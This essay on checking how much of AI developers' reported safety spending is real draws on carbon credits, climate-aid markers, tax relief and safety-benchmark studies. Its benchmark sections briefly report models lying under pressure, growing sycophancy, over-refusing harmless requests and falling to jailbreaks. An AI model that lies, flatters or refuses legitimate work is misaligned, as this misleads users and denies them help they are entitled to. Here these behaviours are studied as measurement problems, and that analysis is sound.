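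A company that cared only about profit might well have pressed on, but it might also have decided that a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would hurt a newly listed company more than a six-week delay would. A comparison with October can't show whether the company acted out of concern for safety or for profit. How long the staff stay in their new jobs also matters. If 100 people went back to their old teams after six weeks, the move would amount to less than 12 person-years of work.

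Comparing a developer with its rivals helps estimate what it would have spent anyway, since they all face much the same market. But this method can give a company credit for spending that hasn't changed. Suppose company A has long spent $200 million a year on safety, while company B spends $50 million. Measured against their average of $125 million, A gets credit for $75 million without changing anything, and B could double its spending to $100 million and get none.

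There are also very few frontier developers, and they influence one another. If one company's safety work shames a rival into hiring a safety team, the rival's extra spending raises the average. The first company would then look less generous by comparison, even though its own work led to the increase.

A new law allows a better comparison if it covers some companies and exempts others. Suppose safety spending rises from 100 units to 160 at the covered companies and from 100 to 130 at the exempt ones. The law's estimated effect is the difference of 30 units, assuming spending would otherwise have grown equally in both groups. That assumption can easily be wrong. If the law covered only the largest developers and took effect just after the Hugging Face break-in, which probably worried those developers most, the estimate would include some of the effect of the break-in. Companies may also start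 to comply before the law takes effect, which raises the "before" figure and makes the estimate too low.

Documents written when managers approved a project come closest to a direct record of the baseline. A budget request may state the project's expected revenue, other uses for its staff, and what would happen if managers rejected it. If a company ranks proposals by expected profit and funds them until the money runs out, an interpretability project that executives funded despite its ranking below the cut-off was probably additional. A request for better security that cites the terms of a bank's contract suggests that the work would have happened anyway. Dates also help, because a subsidy can hardly have caused a project that managers approved before they knew about the subsidy. Documents written after they learned of it are weaker evidence, since the writers may have had a reason to understate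 the baseline.

### What happened with carbon credits

Carbon markets have used this test for decades, usually through some combination of three checks. The investment check is whether a project would have made enough money without selling credits. The barrier check is whether some other obstacle would have stopped it, such as a shortage of trained engineers or banks that won't lend for an unfamiliar technology. The common-practice check is whether others in the area already build such projects without credits.

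Each check has a rough equivalent for AI safety. An auditor could ask whether a safety project would have paid for itself through sales or fewer lawsuits, whether the reward supplied something the company needed but lacked, such as chips, and whether rival developers do the same work without a reward.

Carbon crediting has a poor record. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024) searched almost 65,000 studies for experiments and rigorous comparisons, and found 14 that together covered 2,346 credited projects. They compared the reductions measured in those studies with the reductions credited to the projects. Their analysis covered 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued by the main programmes, and they estimated that 812 million of these probably did not represent real reductions. Their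 abstract puts the real share at less than 16 percent, although those two totals give about 16.5 percent.

That figure combines projects that would have happened anyway with projects that made a difference but overstated it. Efficient cookstoves, for example, achieved about 11 percent of what their credits claimed, but the larger of the two cookstove studies did not test whether the projects were additional. It found exaggerated claims about fuel and stove use. So the figure does not mean that 84 percent of credited projects would have gone ahead without credits.

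The wind-farm studies looked only at whether projects were additional. If wind farms in China had really needed credits, the ones that received them should have been worse investments than the ones built without them. A study of 2,051 projects found no statistically significant evidence of this. In India, researchers looked for wind farms that were built without credits despite being less attractive to investors than credited ones. They found such farms, in less windy places and farther from the grid, in around half of the cases they examined.

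Probst and colleagues explain this by the size of the reward. A wind farm needs a lot of money up front and earns most of it back by selling electricity. Credits add a small, unpredictable amount, so they rarely determine whether anyone builds it. A developer's safety budget could work the same way. A $5 million tax credit is unlikely to determine whether a company does $300 million of refusal training that its customers expect.

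Forest projects in the United States failed in a different way. Owners could earn credits if their land held more carbon than a baseline, which was often the average for that type of forest in the region. One study of 90 projects found that the enrolled land had already been logged less than average for decades, so owners could earn credits without changing how they managed their forests. They were in the same position as company A, whose safety spending had always been above average. After enrolling, some groups of owners logged less and others logged more, and the two effects cancelled out over the whole sample.

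The overall estimate has weaknesses. Probst and colleagues entered the reductions from Chinese wind power and American forest management as zero because the studies found no statistically significant reduction. The true effect could be small but positive, which would raise the total somewhat. Some of the studies also left out possible sources of exaggeration, and accounting for these would lower the total. Several other kinds of project, such as landfill gas, had no suitable studies.

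Credits did much better when they came from projects that destroyed HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that some chemical plants produce as waste. These projects achieved about 68 percent of their claimed reductions. A plant has little reason to pay for destroying the gas unless a law or a credit rewards it. The nearest equivalent in AI developers' safety spending is alignment research that no customer wants.

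### A baseline nobody can observe

Even careful researchers disagree about baselines. Two teams separately studied the same 26 projects to prevent deforestation. One estimated that 10.5 percent of the claimed reductions were real, and the other estimated 18.5 percent. Their results for individual projects were only moderately correlated, at 0.4. Each team had to use statistical methods to construct a comparison forest, and the results depended on how it did so. An analyst of AI developers has far fewer cases to compare.

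The subtraction also magnifies errors. If the true percentages in the ledger were all five points lower than the analyst estimated, additional spending would be $300 million instead of $240 million. If they were five points higher, capped at 100 percent, it would be about $203 million.

A range like that can still answer some questions. Both forest teams found that most of the claimed reductions weren't real. If only additional spending counted towards the call for one-third of research budgets, the ledger company would fall about $3 billion short at either end of the range. Publishing a range of $203 to $300 million would be more useful to readers than publishing $240 million alone.

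In some cases a funder could create a baseline by experiment. In one trial in India, researchers gave an efficient stove to 96 of 187 households, chosen at random. The two groups used about the same amount of firewood, and 40 percent of the households with a new stove kept using the old one. There are too few frontier developers for a trial like this, but a government that offered compute to outside safety researchers, and didn't have enough for every good applicant, could choose among them by lottery and then compare those who received compute with those who didn't.

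Funders can also reward only the kinds of work that companies would probably do almost none of otherwise. Malte Toetzke, who co-wrote the carbon review, suggested in a statement from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024) that markets should allow credits only for projects that are hard to finance otherwise. For AI, a funder might start with the three kinds of research that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect, after checking that the expectation still holds. This restriction would exclude some worthwhile projects, including security work that reduces risk but also protects trade secrets.

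### Companies that started early

A test based on past budgets is unfair to companies that start safety work early. If one company began expensive safety work in 2022, an auditor in 2026 would count that work as part of its baseline, but would give a rival that had done nothing until 2025 credit for catching up. A company that expected such a test might also delay safety work until it would be rewarded.

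One remedy is to use budgets from before anyone proposed the reward. Another is to set the baseline at what the company would do if it didn't care about safety, instead of at last year's spending, as the analyst did with the ledger. Work the company would not do without that motive then counts as additional every year, no matter when it began.

Subsidising safety work that an early mover already does, and would continue to do, produces no new safety work. The American forest credits failed for much the same reason. A government could instead recognise early movers by publishing their totals and keep its money for work that has not yet started. The early mover would still be paying for work that its rivals are subsidised to do, which seems unfair, but this approach avoids paying twice for the same work.

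### Subsidies that replace a company's own money

Suppose a company plans to spend $200 million on alignment research, and a government gives it another $100 million for it. The company spends the grant on alignment, cuts its own contribution to $100 million and moves the savings to capability research. An auditor could trace every dollar of the grant to alignment, but total spending on alignment would still be the $200 million the company had planned, while spending on capability research would rise by $100 million.

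Testing projects one at a time won't show whether the grant increases total safety spending. The company could request money for a project it would never have funded itself, which passes the test, and then cancel a different safety project to save the same amount. The government would have to apply the test to the whole safety budget. It could, for example, pay the $100 million only if total alignment spending reached $300 million. This test would still depend on an estimate of the company's plans, because if the company had always intended to spend $300 million, the grant would not increase its spending.

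Displacement can also happen over time. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* points out that small, visible failures frighten companies and governments into spending more on safety. Work that prevents such failures may therefore reduce later spending, and its long-run net effect may be close to zero. This argument is speculative, and the same logic could make almost any successful safety work look useless. The paper excludes long-shot alignment research and work on verifying treaties from this argument, which have little effect on how many warning signs appear.

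Governments could instead pay for the level of safety a company reaches. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, which summarises joint work with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, compares three policies using a mathematical model of companies racing to develop advanced AI. The first subsidises only what companies spend on safety research. Under the second, an outside auditor examines each company's spending plans, and companies that meet a safety threshold receive a subsidy on all their spending. The third penalises companies that miss the threshold. In the model, the second and third policies can be significantly more effective than the first, both in how much safety they produce and in what they cost.

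Under the second policy, a company qualifies only if it will meet the threshold after it receives the money, so it can't collect the subsidy and then let its safety fall below the threshold. But a company that would have met the threshold anyway still gets paid. Penalties avoid this waste because companies that pass receive nothing. Both policies require an auditor who can measure safety, which is much harder than checking invoices.

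A subsidy can also affect companies that don't receive it. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary of earlier work by the same group, reports that cheaper compute for one developer can raise or lower the total level of safety. If the government subsidizes the most safety-conscious developer, that developer may spend more on safety, but a competitor that fears falling behind may cut its own safety work to catch up. The first developer's extra spending would pass the counterfactual test, but the industry could end up less safe than without the subsidy.

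## The purpose test of whether safety is the overriding reason

An outsider who knows that a project wouldn't have happened anyway still doesn't know how the company will run it. Suppose a company builds a system to monitor its AI agents because it fears losing control of them. A year later the sales team finds that the system also helps with billing, and managers redesign it for that use. The original spending was additional, but safety no longer determines what the staff work on. A purpose test checks what the work is for. It can be lenient or strict, depending on how much weight safety must have against the work's other aims.

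Nobody seems to have published an overriding-purpose test for AI safety work. The nearest rules, Dean and Larsen's definition of capabilities work and the Anthropic tie rule that Soni reported, classify work by its effects, not its purpose. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, includes an option in which auditors verify that a company uses reserved compute for safety research. It gives no rule for deciding what the research is for. The series of tests below is therefore a reconstruction based partly on the rules for climate aid.

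### Five levels of purpose

| Level | What has to be true | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| One purpose | Safety is among the aims | The project proposal mentions it |
| Significant purpose | Safety changed how the company designed the work | An earlier design without the safety features |
| Primary purpose | Safety is the biggest single reason for the work | The approval memo, and a safety result as the main measure of success |
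| Overriding purpose | Safety decides how the work is run when it conflicts with other aims | Past decisions that gave up product gains, and a safety lead whom product managers can't overrule |
| Sole purpose | The work has no other aim | No planned use in a product and no contribution from a product team's budget |

The table separates primary from overriding because safety can be the biggest reason for a project and still give way to a smaller one when the two conflict. Suppose a team trains a model to refuse dangerous requests. Customers complain that the model also refuses harmless chemistry questions, and a product manager wants it to refuse less, although it would then answer a few dangerous questions too. If the developer makes that change, safety was the primary purpose of the training but not the overriding one.

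Safety can be a project's overriding purpose even if the project has other purposes. An alignment team may be glad that its method also makes the model better at following instructions, as long as the team would have kept the method without that benefit. The test applies to choices within the budget the company approved, so a company that declines to double that budget hasn't shown that safety comes second.

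Outsiders with access to company records could check fairly easily who approved a project. Approval by a safety lead with a separate budget is some evidence that safety was the primary purpose, though in a small company one person may approve everything. How the company measures the project's success is more informative than who approved it. A monitoring team whose bonuses depend on catching harmful actions serves a different purpose from one whose bonuses depend on keeping customers, even if the two teams write similar code.

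The best evidence comes from cases where safety conflicts with other goals. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 2025 memo from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives an example. According to the memo, OpenAI reportedly rushed safety evaluations of its GPT-4o model in 2024 to stay ahead of competitors, and an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded the company's own standards for harmful persuasion. Those evaluations existed to find dangers, so safety was presumably their primary purpose. If the reports are right, though, they were only as thorough as the launch date allowed.

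A recorded change of priorities is less useful when it only moves resources from one safety goal to another. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to its safety plans. In May 2026 it moved the target date for the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" projects from 15 May to 30 September. It explained that it was temporarily putting the resources into another of its goals, where it expected greater safety benefits. The entry doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a product launch needed the same people.

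Many projects never face an open conflict. For those, an auditor could ask the company to write down in advance who will decide if one arises and on what grounds, then check later whether the company followed that plan.

### The purpose of the work and the motive of the company

A company might test its models for dangerous capabilities only because a law requires it. Its motive is to avoid a fine, but the purpose of the tests is to find out whether the models are dangerous. If the law prescribes how to run the tests and forbids a release until they are complete, the product team can't cut them short, so safety is the tests' overriding purpose even if nobody at the company cares about it. The tests still fail the counterfactual test when the baseline includes the law.

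A sincere concern for safety can also motivate work that is not itself safety work. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic demonstrates responsible practices and market pressure leads rivals to copy them. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence to have that influence. If sincere concern were enough to make work count as safety work, a company with this strategy could count its entire capability budget, since it needs strong models to influence its rivals. A test of the work's own purpose would exclude that budget without anyone having to judge whether the company's leaders are sincere.

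It would also allow for unflattering motives. In the same essay, Amodei says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. A rival that starts an interpretability team for this reason wants to hire better researchers, but the team may still do its research for the sake of safety. Mowshowitz worries that the recruits' answers are unreliable, because a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite such practices whether or not they affected the decision.

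Motive still helps predict what a developer will do. If the rival finds that recruits no longer care about interpretability, it may close the team or move it to product work. An auditor who rated the team's purpose this year would have to reassess it next year.

### How climate aid handles mixed purposes

Governments that give aid have used a graded purpose test for more than twenty years. In 1998 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) introduced the Rio markers, labels for aid projects that address climate change, biodiversity or desertification. The OECD's *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), a handbook for the officials who assign the labels, explains the scoring.

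A project scores 2, or "principal", if the climate objective was fundamental to its design or to the reason for doing it. The handbook's test is that "the activity would not have been funded but for that objective". A project scores 1, or "significant", if it had other main aims but the donor shaped or adjusted it to help with climate change. It scores 0 if someone examined it and found that it did not target the objective in any significant way. Unexamined projects get no score.

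A principal score depends on whether the project would have existed without the climate objective, and a significant score depends on whether the donor would have designed it the same way without that objective. Neither depends on which objective would take priority in a conflict. Because a project can have several principal objectives, "principal" is a slightly looser standard than "primary" on the ladder, which requires safety to outweigh every other reason.

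Officials score a project on the aims in its documents, not on its results or useful side effects. The handbook gives the example of a programme that helps a health system treat diseases spread by water and insects. The programme can carry the marker if the donor designed it to cope with the extra cases that climate change will bring, but not if its documents leave out climate change, even though it may treat the same patients. This rule keeps officials from claiming credit for unintended benefits, but it also makes the score depend heavily on how the documents are worded.

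The handbook lists features that make a score of 0 more likely, including merely obeying local environmental law, adopting common-sense technology such as efficient lighting, and limiting the harm that the project itself would do. The last of these would be drastic if a government applied it to AI developers, because refusal training exists to limit the harm that a developer's own model would do. Refusal training scores 0 if the project is the whole model, since it is then just a safeguard, but its main aim is plainly safety if it is a project in its own right. A purpose test for AI therefore has to define first what counts as one project, since a company could otherwise choose whichever definition gave the better score.

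### How donors over-applied the markers

Donors score their own projects, and several studies have found that they score generously. Michaelowa and Michaelowa examined 636,962 aid activities from 21 donor countries between 1995 and 2008 in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?* (2010). The donors had marked 10,414 of these as relevant to climate change. Using keyword searches and reading descriptions by hand, the researchers found that 4,321 of the marked activities were clearly related to climate change and 3,226, or about 31 percent, clearly were not. The descriptions of the other 2,867 contained too little information to judge.

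The marked projects included tobacco control, earthquake safety and a "Love movie festival". Belgium had marked a project about the "monetary climate" in the Democratic Republic of Congo. These mistakes look more like haste or confusion than fraud, and the official definition at the time was confusing because it covered only efforts to limit climate change, while the accompanying guidance also mentioned adapting to it. Donors also failed to mark 12,238 projects that had some relation to climate policy. But Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that political factors systematically influenced the scoring, which random mistakes would not explain.

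Donors continued to mislabel projects as climate-related even as they gained experience. Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023), in *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, checked 63,195 projects from 2002 to 2018 that donors had reported as relevant to climate change, and found that 48.6 percent were not. Error rates were higher for each marker separately, at 67.8 percent for adaptation and 64.3 percent for mitigation (limiting climate change), possibly because some projects did concern the climate but carried the wrong marker. The results supported the idea that governments over-report to win votes, but only among the less wealthy donors.

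Donors also inflated the grade of projects that did deserve a marker. Germanwatch, a German environmental group, found adaptation projects scored as principal that should have been scored as significant. By its assessment, the United States had scored more than 80 percent of its adaptation projects too highly, and Japan had done the same with all four of its projects among the ten largest. A developer rating its own work on the ladder would be similarly tempted to call a significant purpose primary, and this would be harder to catch than a safety label on an unrelated project, the equivalent of counting a film festival as climate aid.

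This makes trends hard to interpret. According to Development Initiatives' *Climate finance*, the share of direct government-to-government aid spending with a climate marker has risen from 7 percent to 27 percent since 2009. Some of that increase is surely new effort, but the report also cites a study that found donors had relabelled projects as climate finance halfway through. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, cautions that donors may also be adapting more of their existing projects to suit climate goals, which might be good but isn't new money for climate action.

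Converting a purpose score into an amount of money can overstate how much was spent on that purpose. Devex, a news outlet that covers aid, described a World Bank transport scheme in Chad and Cameroon that would spend $1,734 for every tonne of greenhouse gas it avoided. About $247 million of its cost still counted as climate finance. An analyst told Devex that donors who make a small adjustment to a project but claim a large share of its cost should have to report the expected effect. Some donors count only a set percentage of a marked project's cost when they report to UN bodies, a practice covered in the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied to Rio marker data* (2022). A regulator could similarly count work in full if safety was its primary purpose, and at 40 percent if safety was only a significant purpose. A company would then get some credit for mixed work without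 claiming all of it. However, the 40 percent would be arbitrary, and too generous for a project that safety had barely changed.

Researchers could find these errors because donors submit project descriptions to a public database. AI developers publish no comparable list of projects, so outsiders can't even run a keyword search on their safety spending.

### What research tax relief would count

Research tax relief, another long-standing scheme that rewards companies for a particular kind of work, treats mixed purposes differently. To qualify for the US federal research credit under section 41 of the tax code, a company must seek technological information through a process of experimentation and intend the result to be useful for a new or improved product, process or other part of its business. At least 80 percent of the research activities must be part of that process. If a whole product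 fails the test, the company can apply the test to a smaller component. The credit excludes routine quality-control testing. Britain's rules similarly require a project to seek an advance in science or technology by resolving an uncertainty that a competent professional couldn't readily resolve.

These rules test the purpose of the work, largely regardless of the company's motive. A company can qualify if it wants to make money, and the American rule requires a business use. An alignment experiment could qualify, but so could one that made a model more capable, so the existing credit can't serve as a safety test. Two of its features would be worth copying: a minimum share of the activity must meet the test, and a component can be tested separately if the whole fails.

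ARI proposed a separate credit for AI security, worth 25 percent of qualifying investments. To claim it, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with redactions where necessary, and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. The credit would expire after ten years unless lawmakers renewed it. The memo lists eight areas of qualifying research: governance, security, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI.

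The memo has no purpose test, and several of these areas overlap with ordinary product development. The memo describes alignment as research on making AI systems fit human values, and a company could argue that preference training meets that description. Work on better ways for people and AI to interact might be alignment research or the design of a new chat window. ARI would leave the detailed definitions to the US Treasury and the tax authority, which could still add a purpose test.

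Suppose the company in the invented ledger spent $800 million on safety last year and $1,200 million this year, and officials accepted all of it. If the credit covered only the increase, the company would receive $100 million. The memo could also mean that a company that exceeds last year's total gets a credit on its whole investment, which would be $300 million here. Either way, part of the money would reward preference training that the company would have done anyway for its customers.

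### The ledger under both tests

Assuming safety affected the design of every item in the ledger, each has at least a significant safety purpose. Security and preference training do not qualify as primarily for safety, because their commercial aims are at least as strong. Safety is the primary purpose of the remaining $700 million, which covers refusal training, the legal danger tests, and interpretability and alignment research.

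In this example, refusal training fails at the next level because product managers can loosen it when customers complain. The legal tests pass because the law specifies how the company runs them. The alignment research passes because the safety team chooses the experiments and no product manager can redirect them. Safety is therefore the overriding purpose of $400 million of the spending.

The table combines these ratings with the earlier estimates of what would not have happened without the company's concern for safety, assuming the same laws still applied.

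| Reported as safety | Spent ($ million) | Highest level passed | Additional ($ million) | Passes both tests ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 300 | Primary | 30 | 0 |
| Security of model files | 250 | Significant | 50 | 0 |
| Danger tests required by law | 200 | Overriding | 0 | 0 |
| Preference training that also makes the product better | 250 | Significant | 0 | 0 |
| Interpretability and alignment research | 200 | Overriding | 160 | 160 |
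| Total | 1,200 | | 240 | 160 |

Only $160 million passes both the overriding-purpose test and the counterfactual test. That is about 13 percent of what the company reported and 1.6 percent of its research budget. If the analyst also removed legal requirements from the baseline, $140 million of the spending on danger tests would count as additional, and the total would rise to $300 million.

The purpose ratings depend on judgement as much as the baselines do. If an auditor found a memo showing that the head of product had cancelled an alignment experiment to free chips for a launch, the auditor might downgrade the whole $200 million line to primary, which would leave nothing that passes both tests.

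### Safety that is part of the product

Developers can fairly object that much of the best safety work is part of building the product. The AI Futures Project expects most research to combine safety and capability work.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on "how carefully it is trained". Careful training happens in the same runs that produce the model a company sells. Suppose one company trains its main model with a safer but less efficient method, while a rival uses the riskier method and funds a small, separate alignment laboratory. A strict purpose test applied to whole projects would give the first company no credit, because its training run is product development, but would credit the rival for its laboratory. Companies would then have a reason to move safety staff away from the engineers who most need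 them.

One reply is to test the safety choice instead of the whole project, much as the research credit allows a company to test a component. If the first company's training run cost $560 million with the safer method and would have cost $500 million with the riskier one, the extra $60 million is the cost of safety. That $60 million passes the overriding-purpose test if the company keeps the safer method when product managers ask for the cheaper one. The other $500 million doesn't count, which also avoids the problem with the transport scheme in Chad and Cameroon.

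The same approach would change the ledger's result. The company spends the extra $50 million on security and the extra $30 million on refusal training only because it cares about safety, but the combined test excluded both amounts because they belong to lines with mixed purposes. If an auditor examined them separately and found that product managers couldn't overrule them, the total passing both tests would rise from $160 million to $240 million.

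This reply works only where someone can estimate the cost of the alternative. An engineer's habit of checking results twice, for example, is hard to price. If the safer method is also cheaper, the extra cost is zero, but then the company hardly needs a reward for using it.

Loosening the test to include all mixed work would also be risky. The essay *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that a practical style of alignment work helped the three leading companies push ahead "under the banner of safety". If that history is right, a test that required only a significant safety purpose would have counted much of this work. A stricter test might have counted some of it too, since researchers can put safety first in every decision and still make models more capable.

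## Testing whether the work improves safety more than capability

A third kind of test measures whether models became safer by more than their general ability would explain, regardless of why a developer did the work or whether it would have done it anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call such a gain differential safety progress in *Safetywashing*, and they first checked whether the usual measuring tools could detect it. Developers often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that give each model a score. If scores on a safety benchmark rise whenever models get more capable, a developer can train a bigger model and report the higher score as progress in safety.

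### From a table of scores to one number

Ren and colleagues began with a table of models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They analysed 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions, and separately 27 base models without that training. They rescaled each benchmark's scores to an average of zero and a variance of one, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate the analysis.

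They then used principal component analysis to reduce the table to one column, which gives each model a capability score. The score is the weighted sum of benchmark results that varies most across models. Among chat models, it accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the table.

Finally, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that higher always meant safer. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if the models come in the same order on both, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed. They repeated the calculation with training compute in place of the capability score for the 21 chat models whose compute they could estimate, and got similar results.

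Here are four invented models, with two capability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Maths | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | −1.9 | 45 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 40 | −0.6 | 52 | 35 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 0.6 | 59 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 80 | 1.9 | 66 | 45 |

Model D scores 1.34 standard deviations above average in both knowledge and maths. The method weights each test by 0.71, so D's capability score is 0.71 × 1.34 + 0.71 × 1.34, or about 1.9. Truthfulness, which in this example is just a quiz about facts, has a correlation of 1 with capability. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model past its safeguards, has a correlation of 0.

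Suppose the developer replaces C with D and credits its safety programme with the seven-point rise in truthfulness. Truthfulness also rose by seven points from A to B and from B to C, so D's capability alone predicts its score of 66, and this test detects no additional effect from the safety programme.

Suppose a team retrains C to be more honest. Its capability stays the same and its truthfulness rises from 59 to 65, six points above the prediction. If the retraining had also moved C halfway to D in capability, the prediction would have been 62.5, and only 2.5 of the six points would count as a safety gain. Subtracting the prediction gives partial credit to work with mixed purposes, and nobody has to decide which purpose came first. Applying the method to individual projects extends the published work, because Ren and colleagues tested only benchmarks. Predictions for real models would be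 much less certain than the ones here, which come from a straight line through invented points.

### Which safety scores tracked capability

Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below 0.40 as low. As examples of high correlation, they give the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, which correlate at about 0.82, and capability benchmarks, which correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. The table shows some of their results for chat models.

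| What the benchmark is supposed to test | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, for research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday moral norms | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| Knowing how confident to be | RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
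| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined largely measured capability. On some others, scores correlated negatively with capability, meaning that more capable models did worse. This is almost inevitable for WMDP, because models lose marks for knowing dangerous facts. Less obviously, more capable models also tended to be more sycophantic. If a much more capable model is no more sycophantic than its predecessor, the developer may therefore have made real progress.

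The name of a research area was a poor guide to its correlation with capability. In BBQ, a test of social bias, the correlation was −0.37 for ambiguous questions and 0.77 for questions whose answer is given in the text. The BBQ paper presented the second set as a comparison for the first, but Google DeepMind and other developers have reported it as a safety result.

The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for RMS calibration error. The Brier score adds a calibration error to a second term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if its calibration hasn't improved. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods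 on the same model.

Ren and colleagues name three sources of safetywashing. First, people tend to label research as safety work if it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher. Second, companies under pressure report safety scores that rise with capability, for public relations. Third, researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers. The correlations show that all this would be easy to do, but not how often anyone has done it.

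### What later studies confirmed and changed

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they used in their main analysis, and confirmed that some safety benchmarks track capability. Model rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability rankings than to one another, though the relationship was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after.

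Desai and colleagues' results on bias were less reassuring than those of the 2024 study, which had found most of its bias benchmarks fairly independent of capability. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. The researchers say this accuracy score is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

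Their results also make it harder to speak of a single safety gain, because benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked models quite differently. A developer could improve on one test of bias while getting worse on another. The scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the subject did, so two safety scores may agree partly because an AI judge marked both.

Refusal benchmarks clearly measured something other than capability, and so did over-refusal benchmarks, which check whether a model turns down harmless requests. But models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. Training that raises a model's refusal score without changing its capability would pass the subtraction test, even if it had only made the model too cautious. Anyone using the test on refusal training should look at both scores.

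*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that how closely AI agents' safety scores tracked their capability depended on the metric. One benchmark, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and say which were unsafe. The correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 for balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly calls safe. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, as Ren and colleagues had also warned. A model that called every record safe would get a perfect specificity score.

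The specificity figure was 0.85 when Wang and colleagues had tested only nine models, and it fell to 0.16 with 20. This is a reason for caution about any correlation based on a couple of dozen models, including those in the 2024 study. Their jailbreak results also differed from that study's, in which more capable models resisted jailbreaks less well, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.43. Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship across 21 models (0.08) and a modest positive one across 41 (0.34). They used different jailbreaks and models from the 2024 study, and the change between their own two groups could be chance, so it's too early to say that capability now helps models resist jailbreaks.

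Other work supports the idea that developers can improve safety separately from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) introduced a test that separates honesty from accuracy, which TruthfulQA had failed to do. The researchers first give a model a prompt that pressures it to lie about a fact. They then ask about the fact several times without the pressure to find out what the model believes, and count its first statement as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Across 27 models, training compute correlated at 0.87 with accuracy but −0.60 with honesty.

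*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found much the same among open models, where larger models tended to be more accurate but were not consistently more honest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69 percent for honesty when it reasoned at length before answering, and 74 percent when it didn't.

*The MASK Benchmark* includes an experiment similar to the project test in the invented example. The researchers adjusted the internal representations of Llama-2-13B, an open model, to favour honesty, and its honesty score rose by 13.1 percent. Since the underlying model stayed the same, a bigger training run can't explain the gain. An auditor would still want capability scores from before and after the adjustment. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of AI agent failures, concludes that safety-specific training reduced vulnerability substantially more than general capability gains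 would predict.

### Safety research that makes models more capable

The subtraction test measures the safety gain left over after accounting for capability, but it doesn't penalise a project for making models more capable. A method could pass the test and still speed up the development of more dangerous models, so evaluators should report a separate figure for capability spillover.

Preference training is the best-known case. Raters often prefer the more competent of two answers. Ren and colleagues used two benchmarks for alignment with human preferences, and scores on them had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. Some of the best base models beat many chat models on the first benchmark, despite lacking the chat models' extra training. A developer can therefore raise its scores either by making a model follow people's wishes more closely or by making it more capable.

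A second case is scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they don't fully understand. Researchers often test their methods on hard question sets such as QuALITY and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Scores on both correlated strongly with capability, at 0.89 and 0.78. Ren and colleagues argue that many oversight methods amount to ways of getting better answers to such questions, and that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to describe work that improves mathematical performance.

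That criticism is fair for a project that reports only the model's own score. But GPQA was designed for studying how human experts could get reliable information from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment should measure how often the experts answer correctly with the system's help, including when the system tries to mislead them. If their accuracy rises while the model stays the same, oversight has improved, even if GPQA scores closely track capability.

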